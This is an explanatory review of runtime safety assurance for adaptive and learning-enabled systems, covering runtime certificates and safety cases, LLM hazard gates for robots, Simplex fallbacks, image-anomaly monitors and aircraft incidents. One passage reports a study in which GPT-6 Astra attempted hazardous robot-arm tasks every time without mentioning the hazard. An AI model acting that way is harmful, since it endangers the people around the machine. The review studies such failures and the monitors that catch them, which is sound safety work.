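Now suppose the implement is unusually heavy and the tractor's software retunes its acceleration control. The certificate covered only the original settings, so it no longer applies. If the tractor also stores its safety case, the software can check when each piece of evidence is valid, and may find that a braking test is valid only for the old settings. It could then repeat the test, find a line of argument that does not rely on it, or reduce what the tractor guarantees. Engineers must have defined the test beforehand, and for the time being Trapp also restricted the software to lines of argument they had prepared. If the new settings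 fail a check, the tractor returns to the old ones.

The prepared test may also be the wrong one. If the implement carries liquid that surges forward when the tractor brakes, a braking test for solid loads proves little. With verification and validation models, the software would design a test for the moving load, decide what result counts as a pass, and trace any failure to its cause. Trapp considered this far from serious practical use. Engineers have to show that their test tools give correct results, and Trapp thought that doing so for these tools was sometimes harder than proving the system itself safe.

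Trapp's thesis also adds a level that the 2014 scale lacked, in which the software repeats the safety analysis for a hazard that engineers still specify. Each machine would carry a fault tree, a model of how component faults can lead to the hazard, and the software would join the trees when the machines connect. It could then look for faults that would cause the hazard on their own and check that each has a suitable countermeasure. A watchdog timer, for example, can detect an acceleration command that arrives late, but not one with the wrong value.

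Finally, the combination may create a hazard that neither manufacturer considered. For example, the tractor could tip over when turning on a slope if the implement has raised a tall boom. At the level of hazard analysis, the software would have to recognise this, estimate the risk and set a new safety goal, such as never turning on a slope with the boom raised. The existing safety case contains no argument for the new goal, so the software would also have to devise the countermeasure, the tests and the argument. People would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable, because measurement cannot settle that.

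### Flexibility against acceptance

Trapp and Schneider distinguish between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". With a known unknown, engineers anticipated the kind of situation but could not tell which version would occur. The new implement is a known unknown as long as it uses a type of command the industry has already defined. With an unknown unknown, the system has to adapt to a situation nobody anticipated. Sometimes changing the design is enough, as with the retuned acceleration control, and sometimes the requirements have to change too, as with the boom.

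Certificates work only for known unknowns, meaning situations anticipated in advance. A certificate lists conclusions without the reasons for them, so the software cannot work out whether a guarantee still holds in a situation the certificate does not cover. A safety case includes those reasons. It may also be more efficient when there are too many anticipated situations to cover one by one in a certificate.

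Trapp and Schneider expected authorities to become less willing to approve a system as more of the safety work moves into it, because the software then has more responsibility and is more complex. They also expected software that chooses among predefined variants to be more acceptable than software that modifies its safety models freely. They had no practical experience with this and called their ranking "a qualitative estimation". The ranking is plausible, but it rests on their judgement as safety engineers, not on decisions by any authority.

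Trapp and Schneider's proposal includes an exception to the trade-off. A "safety bag" is a conventional monitor that detects dangerous behaviour and intervenes. If engineers could build one that caught every safety-related failure of a module, the module would need no further assurance, however flexibly it adapted. Acceptance would then depend on the safety bag. Trapp and Schneider noted, however, that such monitors still had very limited effectiveness in practice.

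Because no single level suits a whole system, they proposed choosing a level for each module. Each module would use only as much runtime assurance as its adaptation requires, and would provide a certificate to the others. In the tractor, an engine controller with a few fixed modes might need only a certificate, while the software that adapts to implements might hold a safety case as well. Engineers would keep the most adaptive modules small. Modules that share a processor depend on one another more closely than separate machines do, so the software that integrates them might also need a safety case.

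### What existed in 2014

Trapp and Schneider counted what researchers had produced at each level, without aiming for a complete list. In safety engineering they found no established method at any level. Rushby's runtime certification came closest, and they placed it at the level of safety cases. Research on adaptive systems had produced one method at the certificate level, conditional safety certificates. Eight publications on runtime checks offered a foundation for safety cases but did not directly support them. Neither field had anything at the two highest levels.

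One of the eight publications did use hazard analysis in operation. In a method by Priesterjahn and colleagues, the system considers the probability of each hazard and the potential damage before it allows a reconfiguration. Trapp explained in 2015 that this falls short of the highest level because the system uses the hazard analysis to monitor itself but does not revise the analysis when its requirements change. Trapp found no significant results on revising it.

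Trapp and Schneider therefore recommended starting with certificates, for systems that connect freely but adapt only to anticipated situations. They thought that industry needed this most urgently and that assessors were very likely to accept it.

### Assurance cases that software can evaluate

A running system can use a safety case only if software can interpret it. Engineers usually draw safety arguments as diagrams, but the boxes contain ordinary sentences. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) explains a standard format that addresses this. An argument in this format can link each piece of evidence to the file or model it comes from, express claims in a formal language and include counter-arguments.

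Wei and colleagues thought the best balance on Trapp and Schneider's scale was at the level of assurance cases. In their view, a certificate alone contains too little information to determine whether a system is safe, while tests and hazard analyses that adapt in operation are "not realistic" because they take so much human effort. They described a design from DEIS, a European research project, in which sensor data update the models that serve as evidence and an algorithm periodically re-evaluates the assurance case.

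Researchers in the same project also took the more cautious option. In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider, Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2020) used certificates for trucks that drive close together to save fuel. They moved only the minimum into operation, which was matching the trucks' guarantees and demands and monitoring the conditions behind them. Engineers had already identified the hazard, a gap between two trucks that is shorter than the safe distance.

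In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) evaluated an underwater vehicle's assurance case every 50 milliseconds, using simulated sensor data. One claim in the argument is that obstacle readings stay within specified ranges. The engineers' rule for this claim requires, for instance, a distance between −50 and 50 along each horizontal axis and a depth between −10 and 0. If a reading falls outside its range, the software marks that part of the argument as invalid, and the vehicle can read the result and stop.

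This is a clear example of a safety case at runtime, but the check is simple. A sensor stuck at a plausible value would pass it. The initial values in the vehicle's model, which are all zero, would also pass, so the rule cannot detect that no reading has arrived. Evaluation is also slow. The largest evaluation across the study's two systems covered 5,689 model elements and took 4.1 seconds. One that size could not finish within 50 milliseconds, so the vehicle would have to limit its frequent checks to the parts of the argument that depend on live data.

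The study also measured how much time the tools save engineers before deployment. An engineer with full tool support took 87 minutes to develop a power supply unit and its assurance case, while another who worked entirely by hand took 505 minutes. Because only one person used each method, some of the difference may be due to the individuals.

In *ACCESS* a claim is either valid or invalid. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate a degree of confidence instead. Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. From r successes and s failures, they calculate three numbers that add up to 1:

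- belief = r/(r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558. In operation, a monitor looks at ten camera frames at a time and counts a failure whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. If one frame in ten fails, adding these results to the test results would lower the belief only to 0.9555, a very weak response to a possible danger. The method therefore also shifts some belief directly to disbelief whenever a failure occurs, so confidence drops at once and recovers gradually over later frames without failures.

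People still write the argument and choose the threshold for a failure. The experiment also relied on the simulator for the true positions of the cones, which a real car would lack. On the road, the monitor would need another source of information to identify cones that the detector had missed.

*ACCESS* and the cone detector both automate evaluating an argument, but neither constructs a new one. Methods for assurance in operation are also generally not well integrated with design-time verification results, according to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025). Without that integration, a failed check in operation may not reveal which earlier proofs it undermines.

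### Measuring hazards that engineers have listed

Researchers have also moved parts of risk assessment into operation. In *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems*, Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues (2019) combine a pre-deployment safety analysis with evidence from operation to recommend actions that keep a system close to its safe states. Their approach resembles the level that Trapp added in 2015. They illustrate it with an abstract example of a vehicle platoon.

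Other methods work directly from the engineers' list of hazards. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) assigns a supervisor to each item in a vehicle's hazard analysis. The supervisor determines the current driving situation and checks for the hazards associated with it. If it detects one, it applies a prepared safety action until the vehicle is safe again.

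*Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) begins with a common definition of risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Probabilities are hard to estimate while a robot is working beside someone, so the method calculates hazard indicators from measurable quantities such as speed and distance. Such an indicator could show that the tractor's risk of tipping over was rising as it turned faster, but only if engineers had already identified tipping over as a hazard.

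Even this limited use of risk is unusual. According to *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), self-adaptive systems have largely ignored estimated risk when deciding how to adapt. Designers still estimate the risk, although it may change once the system is running.

### Does any system identify new hazards for itself?

Language models have made this question more practical because they have general knowledge about what can cause harm. Engineers already use them to help analyse hazards at design time. *ARGOS* (2026) points out that such tools usually start from a fixed list of a robot's functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", and retrieve the risks of each. This does not work for a robot that accepts any instruction in ordinary language, because an instruction can create a situation that nobody listed. Carrying a cup is usually harmless, but not if the cup contains boiling water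 and the robot has to hand it to a small child. *ARGOS* proposes deducing such hazards from combinations of attributes.

A model may attempt a hazardous task even when it can recognise the hazard. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm by repeatedly choosing the next motion, in tasks that included putting a knife in a toy basket. In 15 trials with hazardous instructions, the model attempted the task every time, completed it in four and never mentioned the hazard. Grover then tested asking the model separately, before the first motion, whether it would carry out the instruction. This check would have stopped all 15 hazardous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones. The model could recognise the hazards, but the control loop did not prompt it to check for them.

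Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, build a more detailed hazard analysis into the robot's software. Their system, SafeGate, handles each command in three steps:

1. A language model looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what is known about the person the robot is serving. It considers physical and psychological harm, the robot's limitations, and dangers that the result of the task might create later.
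2. The software matches each hazard to a library of templates written by people. A template contains the conditions that prevent the hazard, such as a minimum distance from a person.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens next. SafeGate rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and asks for clarification if critical information is missing. If it authorises the command, it monitors the templates' conditions while the robot works and halts the robot if one fails.

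If a hazard matches no template, SafeGate does not carry out the command and asks the user to create a new template.

On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8 per cent of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, the language model SafeGate used, to judge the commands directly, it also authorised none of the unsafe ones, but only 51.8 per cent of the safe ones. SafeGate's extra structure therefore mainly reduced false alarms. Two earlier methods, which check commands or plans against constraints, authorised 26 and 39 per cent of the unsafe commands. SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a simulated home, but all of them were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. The researchers reported only qualitative results for trials with a real robot.

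SafeGate performs part of the work at the top of Trapp and Schneider's scale. It can identify a hazard that engineers did not list for a particular command and estimate its severity. But for a new kind of hazard, it does not work out the preventive conditions or produce the evidence and argument that a safety case would need. It leaves the new template to the user, who, like the farmer who couples two machines, may not be a safety expert. The fixed rules also apply only to hazards that the language model reports, so if the model misses one, SafeGate may authorise the command without any condition to prevent that hazard.

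## Why were these ideas taken up for systems that learn?

SafeGate's language model is a learning-enabled component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a written specification. Other examples are neural networks that steer vehicles or find objects in camera images. Certifiers can examine little in such a component before deployment, and its test results support a safety argument only under an assumption about future inputs. Researchers therefore turned to methods that run while the system operates.

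### The assumption behind a learned component

DO-178C requires developers to show that software implements its requirements and has no unintended functions. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation for the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, pointed out that engineers cannot trace anything in a neural network's code to a requirement. Coverage tests, which reveal code that the tests never reached, do not help either, because a network performs much the same arithmetic on every input and a single image can exercise nearly all of its code. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, wrote that engineers often choose learning because they cannot write a full specification. For example, nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a runway.

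Without a specification, most of the evidence has to come from tests. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, describe training as sophisticated curve fitting. Developers adjust the network until it gives the right answers on the training examples, and hope that it does equally well on inputs in between. Adversarial examples are evidence that it does not. In these images, a change too small for a person to notice makes a network misclassify an object. Jha and colleagues worry less about attackers than about the implication that a correctly classified image may have several misclassified neighbours only a few pixels away. More testing is not a practical remedy, because studies they cite estimate that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety would take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles of driving.

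Conditions may also change after testing, for instance when a camera ages or a new kind of vehicle appears on the road. Some components keep learning in operation, which can invalidate an assurance case that a certifier has already accepted, as Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) note in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*.

In terms of Rushby's theorems, the argument for a learned component therefore depends on the assumption that present inputs resemble the training and test data. Engineers could support the warehouse cart's assumption about pedestrians by putting barriers along the route, but they cannot fix in advance what a camera will see over several years. They can check the assumption about inputs in operation with an input monitor, or use runtime assurance to keep the system safe even when that assumption is false.

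### Robots that learn from their co-workers

*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* was an early attempt to extend just-in-time certification to learning. ISO/TS 15066, the international guidance then being prepared for robots that share a workspace with people, relied on experts to analyse each task before deployment and set limits such as the robot's maximum speed and its minimum distance from a person. This approach does not suit a robot that learns by demonstration, because the worker defines the task after deployment and is exposed to the robot while it learns.

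The paper proposed that safety requirements should constrain the learning process as well as its result. A planner could discard any plan that breaks a speed limit, for example. In earlier research, a robot learning by trial and error made fewer failed attempts when a human teacher steered its choice of actions towards particular objects. The paper suggested using similar guidance to keep such robots away from dangerous actions.

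The robot could also learn in a simulation first, but this would require an accurate model of the person, and a model of one worker might not suit another. The paper reported no experiment and did not settle how to express safety requirements in a form that a learning algorithm can use.

### Runtime assurance

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which can switch a system to a trusted fallback. In a doctoral dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) connects it with *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha.

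Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, using only operations that cannot add, remove or alter an item. A simple, verified check then tests whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

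Controlling a machine is harder, because software often cannot check whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex instead rejects any command that might take the machine outside the conditions in which the fallback can stabilise it, and allows the rest. Sha found the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

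The untrusted component can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system detected the danger, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

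The system did not need a model of the pilot, and a similar system would not need an analysis of a neural network's inner workings. Engineers can also retrain the network without verifying the fallback again, which is a great advantage if the network keeps learning. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

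The monitor must switch to the fallback while it can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "safe set" for the states from which the system can continue to obey the safety rules. These states correspond to the winning states in Rushby's game.

The size of the safe set depends on the fallback. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and the fallback is to brake. If the car does not speed up in the meantime, the monitor must switch before the distance to the wall falls below

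d = vτ + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, a is its deceleration under braking and τ is the longest possible delay before the brakes act. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, d is 6 + 25 = 31 metres. If a wet road halves the deceleration, d rises to 56 metres, and a monitor that still used 31 would switch 25 metres too late. The fallback therefore has assumptions of its own, although engineers can state and test a braking distance far more easily than the behaviour of a neural network.

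Some designs adjust an unsafe command just enough to make it safe, without handing control to a fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that such filters can cause chattering (rapid switching of the control signal) and must solve an optimisation problem in operation. The paper describes Simplex as more suitable for machines with limited computing power and tight deadlines. It extends Simplex to several candidate controllers, whose safe regions the system constructs in operation from analysis done at design time.

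A command can also be safe when it is issued but prevent the vehicle from completing its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether a vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget and without entering restricted areas. A detour that avoids every obstacle would fail this check if it left too little of the budget to finish the route.

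In SafeGate, the fallback is to halt the robot. Other cases are harder, and Cofer asked whether engineers can define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for braking before a wall, but Dario and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network for recognising objects in images.

### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

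In Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers tested both approaches on aircraft taxiing. In the demonstration Cofer presented, a neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the steering depended on this estimate. To provoke failures, the engineers trained the network badly. For example, they trained one version only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon.

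Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional means. One used GPS measurements of the aircraft's velocity, another detected the centreline with ordinary image processing, and the third used acceleration measurements. The software continually selected the monitor with the highest confidence. If the aircraft was straying too far, or would do so before it could stop, the software ordered it to slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data, so that the aircraft could resume normal taxiing when they did.

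Cofer reported that the monitors intervened to maintain safety when the network was badly trained, but gave no figures. The task was also an easy one for this design, because several other instruments could measure the distance that the network estimated.

Asaadi and colleagues, working in the same programme, did publish figures. They calculated how confident the system should be that the aircraft was within two metres of the centreline. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that links the probabilities of several variables at one moment to their probabilities at the next. The model uses the camera image, the neural network's estimates and the output of a detector for unusual images to calculate a probability for each of nine ranges of the aircraft's true position. The confidence is the sum of the probabilities for the seven ranges within two metres of the centreline.

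The model also forecasts this confidence about two seconds ahead. The researchers chose that period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the two-metre limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reached 30 per cent, the claim that the aircraft was taxiing safely no longer held. The threshold was a compromise, based on engineering judgement, between the risk of running off the runway and the risk of stopping too often.

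In a flight simulator, the researchers compared the model with the neural network alone, under conditions they had not used to develop either. An offset is a position more than two metres from the centreline, and a false alarm is an acceptable position mistaken for an offset.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Offsets recognised: network / model | False alarms: network / model |
|---|---|---|---|
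| Afternoon | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 15% / 0% |
| Afternoon | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 17% / 0% |
| Afternoon | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 100% | 13% / 0% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 0% / 20% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 0% / 2% |

Under an overcast sky at 12:15, the network almost always placed the aircraft near the centreline, even when it was not. The model corrected this but raised many false alarms. At 11:45 it still missed a fifth of the offsets. The model was also partly learned, since it included 280 decision trees that the researchers trained on runway images. Its results therefore depend on the same kind of assumption as the network's, and the two might fail together.

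A later paper on taxiing, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), uses safety measurements from operation to revise the risk assessment behind the safety case. This addresses slow changes that a monitor predicting two seconds ahead would not detect.

### How to recognise an unfamiliar image

A detector for unusual images can work in several ways. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, used one of them in a simulated self-driving car, whose neural network chose the car's path from camera images. The method has four steps:

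1. Engineers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images well if they resemble its training data, which here consisted of 6,000 simulated scenes in clear and rainy weather, and usually less well if they do not.
2. They measure the reconstruction error on a separate set of familiar images.
3. In operation, the software measures the error on each new image and calculates p, the proportion of familiar images with an error at least as large. A small p means that the image is unusual.
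4. The software combines the values of p from successive images into a score, which rises when unusual images keep arriving.

A simple way to calculate the score is to start at 1 and multiply by 1/(2√p) for each image. An image with p = 0.5 multiplies the score by about 0.7, and one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Three images in a row with p = 0.01 raise it from 1 to 125. If every image is an independent sample of familiar conditions, the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. Each video frame looks much like the one before, so the frames are not independent and false alarms may be more common on the road.

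The detector recognised unusually bright scenes very accurately but slowly. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 98 per cent. Together with simpler detectors for blurred and blocked cameras, it increased the time for each cycle of the driving software from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels more than three metres in 0.217 seconds.

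### From an unusual image to a risk of collision

An alarm from such a detector does not show how dangerous the situation is. ReSonAte therefore combines the detector's score with a bow-tie diagram, which engineers use to show how threats can lead to an accident and which barriers could prevent it. The threats were pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path. The neural network was the first barrier, and automatic emergency braking was the second. In simplified form,

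collision rate = threat rate × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

where b is the probability that the network copes with a threat and c is the probability that the emergency braking works if it does not. Suppose there is one threat a minute, b is 0.9 and c is 0.8. The rate is then 0.02 collisions a minute. If glare reduces b to 0.5, the rate rises to 0.1, and the software could stop the car.

The researchers estimated b from 300 simulated scenes in which another vehicle was the only threat. The value of b depended on the detector's score and on whether each of the three cameras was blurred or blocked. The value of c fell in heavy rain, which made the radar less reliable.

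They then compared the estimates with the actual collisions in 608 simulated runs with varied weather and camera faults. The estimates fit the collisions considerably better than a constant rate did, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7 (higher is better). The constant rate was a demanding baseline because it was the true average of the same runs, which nobody could have known beforehand. Estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high.

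The average was 0.829 collisions a minute, so the car had a better than even chance of crashing in any given minute, which made the estimates easy to test. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that accidents in a mature system come from rare combinations of conditions, which random simulations seldom produce. The experiment therefore shows that the method can rank dangerous conditions, but not that it can estimate the much lower risks a certifier would accept.

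### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Dario and colleagues divide current monitors for learned components into three types and apply them to a system that detects runways in images taken during landing. An operational design domain monitor checks that the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, so it might reject an image taken in fog if those conditions are clear weather. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for images unlike the training data, such as a runway with unusual markings. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for inputs on which the network is likely to be wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. One sign of a likely error is that the network detects an object in one frame and loses it in the next.

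The distinction matters because unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. A network may interpret an unusual runway correctly and fail on an ordinary one, in which case even a monitor that detects unfamiliar images perfectly would stop a safe landing and allow a dangerous one. Dario and colleagues recommend combining the types, since none covers every threat. Most existing detectors were designed for classifying whole images, and few can handle the harder task of locating objects within them.

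Jha and colleagues consider input monitors prudent but think they add little to assurance, because changing a few pixels can often defeat them. There are also theoretical limits on what any such monitor can detect.

The system must also respond to an alarm. *MoDALAS* treats this as a problem for self-adaptive systems, and uses models to manage how a system adapts when its learned behaviour cannot be relied on in the current context.

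### Checking a learned proof a few seconds ahead

Training can produce a proof of safety along with a controller. The proof is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state. B must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the controller must never let it fall below zero. If all three conditions hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state. But B is often a neural network too, so it may violate the conditions in some states.

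Verifying B for every state before deployment quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. If six variables describe the system and the check needs 100 points for each, it has to cover 100⁶, or a trillion, points. A single path through those states might need only about 100. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks only the states the system could reach within a short time. At each observation, the monitor calculates a region that contains all of these states and verifies the conditions throughout it. If the verification fails, the monitor issues a warning, which can trigger a fallback.

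The monitor must check far enough ahead to leave time for the fallback. If a vehicle needs three seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must verify 3.2 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds. In a case study of a satellite approaching another spacecraft, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation.

This is close to the short look ahead that Rushby had in mind in 2007, and it also depends on a model, in this case a model of how the system moves. If a gust of wind can push a drone outside the calculated region, the check may approve an unsafe state.

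A failed check can also show engineers where the proof is wrong. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) presents a method that monitors a controller together with its certificate and uses the results to repair both.

### Assuring the system's model of the world

A self-driving car uses perception to build a model of its surroundings and plans its actions with that model. A monitor built from conventional software can check whether a planned action is safe, but only if it has accurate positions for other road users. If the monitor uses simpler perception than the car, it may intervene wrongly. For example, when a car moves over to leave room for a cyclist, a lane-keeping monitor might steer it back towards the cyclist. If the monitor needs perception as good as the car's, it will probably have to use learned components as well.

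Jha and colleagues therefore proposed to focus assurance on the model of the world. The model must be "safely approximate", which means that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe in reality. It need not be exact, and may rule out some safe actions.

In their design, the software uses the model to predict the next sensor readings and compares them with the actual readings. A small difference suggests that the model is accurate, and the software makes a small correction. A large difference may mean that a sensor is faulty, that the model is wrong or that something unexpected has happened. A second level of software uses general knowledge about roads to work out which. Suppose a camera detects a bicycle on a motorway where a van was a moment ago. If bicycles are not allowed there, the software can infer that the bicycle is a picture painted on the back of the van.

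Jha and colleagues use the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 to illustrate the problem. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time, it stopped using the record of her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted her path. A system that relied on its existing model would be less likely to discard that record because of a single sensor reading.

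The second level can also add objects that the sensors cannot see. If a truck blocks the view, the software can add a possible vehicle behind it, and the car will avoid any manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the vehicle were real. Such additions only make the car more cautious, so Jha and colleagues argue that mistakes in this kind of reasoning cannot make the model less safe.

The model still depends on learned perception, however, so a consistent error could go unnoticed. Jha and colleagues consider a car whose perception system cannot detect red cars. Its model therefore contains no red cars and predicts that the sensors will detect none. They detect none, so the difference between prediction and observation stays small until the car hits a red car.

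Jha and colleagues argue that engineers must find such systematic errors during development. The engineers would show the perception software simulated scenes and compare the model it builds with the simulated world, whose contents they know exactly. Because a systematic error affects many situations, Jha and colleagues thought that a few million simulated miles could be enough, far fewer than a search for every rare accident would need. Rare and brief errors would be left to the comparison of predictions with sensor reports.

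This division is sensible, but the paper is conceptual and has no case study. It describes checking that large differences always appear when they should as a critical next step. The simulated tests also reintroduce the original assumption in another form. If simulated red cars differ from real ones in ways that affect the network, the software could detect every red car in the simulation and still miss red cars on the road.

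## What can a system not find out about its own safety?

Like the car that cannot detect red cars, systems without learned components can have blind spots. Some come from limits on what the system can observe, and others from gaps in the hazards its designers considered or in the models they gave it.

### Faults that leave no trace

A monitor can sometimes infer a fault that no sensor measures directly. Bollig analyses when this is possible. Suppose a machine sends out a steady "running" signal and may develop a hidden fault:

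- If a warning signal always follows the fault two steps later, a monitor can detect every such fault within two steps.
- If a warning always follows, but after a delay with no upper limit, the monitor will detect the fault eventually, perhaps too late to prevent harm.
- If the "running" signal simply continues, faulty and healthy runs look identical, and no monitor can tell them apart.

Given a model of the machine, engineers can work out before deployment which case applies.

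In Rushby's view, the Boeing 777 that went out of control near Perth could not have monitored its assumption that at most one accelerometer was faulty, because a system cannot always detect its faulty components. However, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) that the system had detected its faulty accelerometers.

The unit that measured the aircraft's motion had six accelerometers. In June 2001 the fifth failed and began to give false high readings. The unit stopped using it, and a maintenance computer recorded the fault. On 1 August 2005, as the aircraft climbed through 38,000 feet, the sixth accelerometer failed. The unit stopped using the sixth but started using the fifth again, because its software did not check the stored fault record at start-up. The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet while its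 indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The instruments indicated at the same time that it was close to flying too fast and close to flying too slowly. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned safely to Perth.

A monitor could therefore have counted the faulty accelerometers by reading the record. But the assumption that failed was that the unit would keep excluding a faulty accelerometer after a restart.

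When a system cannot check an assumption, it can still watch for the consequences of a violation. The 777's flight computer did this by comparing the unit's acceleration values with those from a separate backup unit, which made the first pitching movement less severe. But consequences may appear very late. For four years the unit ignored the faulty accelerometer, so the false readings did not affect the flight controls. The sixth accelerometer then failed only about a second before the crew noticed the upset.

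The comparison must also be able to detect the kind of fault that occurs. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes an Airbus A330 with three such units, one of which began to send intermittent false values in October 2008. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to false spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, which injured at least 110 passengers. The other two units did not prevent this.

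### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The 777's designers did not consider what would happen if an accelerometer failed with high readings, the unit restarted and a second accelerometer then failed. According to the ATSB, the requirements did not include this sequence, so nobody tested it. Monitors derived from the safety argument would have had the same gap. Rushby describes standard hazard analyses as approximate searches through the states a system can reach, in which engineers follow only some paths. If a hazard lies on a path that nobody followed, the safety argument contains no claim about it and gives no reason to monitor it.

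Designers had included a comparison function in the flight computer to moderate false outputs from the unit. Analysis and testing then indicated that such outputs could not occur, and the designers concluded that the function was no longer necessary. Boeing kept it anyway, and it reduced the severity of the upset. If engineers had kept only the checks that the safety analysis called for, they would have removed it. The crew also had no checklist for unreliable airspeed. Boeing provided one for its other aircraft types but had designed the 777 to prevent the problem.

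An unwritten assumption can also start out true and become false. Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the main cause of failure in certified software, partly because software stays the same while its surroundings change. Suppose engineers measured the warehouse cart's braking distance on bare concrete, and the owner later coats the floor with smooth paint. The cart now needs more distance to stop, but no monitor will check the floor if nobody recorded its type as an assumption.

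The best reply is to add monitors that do not depend on a list of hazards, such as anomaly monitors and comparisons with independent equipment. The cart could detect the slippery floor by comparing its actual deceleration with the usual value each time it brakes, even if nobody had thought of paint. Monitors like this can reveal some unwritten assumptions, but a long period without alarms does not show that none remain. After the upset, the unit's manufacturer tested its new software against a sequence engineers now know about, in which several parts fail and the unit is then restarted.

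### Properties that never receive a final verdict

Some properties cannot be monitored even when they are stated exactly. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines a monitor's verdict as "true" if every possible continuation of the run observed so far satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

However long a system monitors its own execution, its verdict on whether it eventually grants every request stays inconclusive. If a request is still waiting, the system might grant it later, so the verdict cannot be "false". Even if the system has granted every request so far, it might ignore the next one, so the verdict cannot be "true" either.

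Bauer and colleagues adopt a definition from Pnueli and Zaks, under which a property is monitorable if a final verdict remains possible whatever has happened so far. They built monitors for 97 formal specifications that other researchers had collected from real applications. For 43 of them, the monitor could only return "inconclusive".

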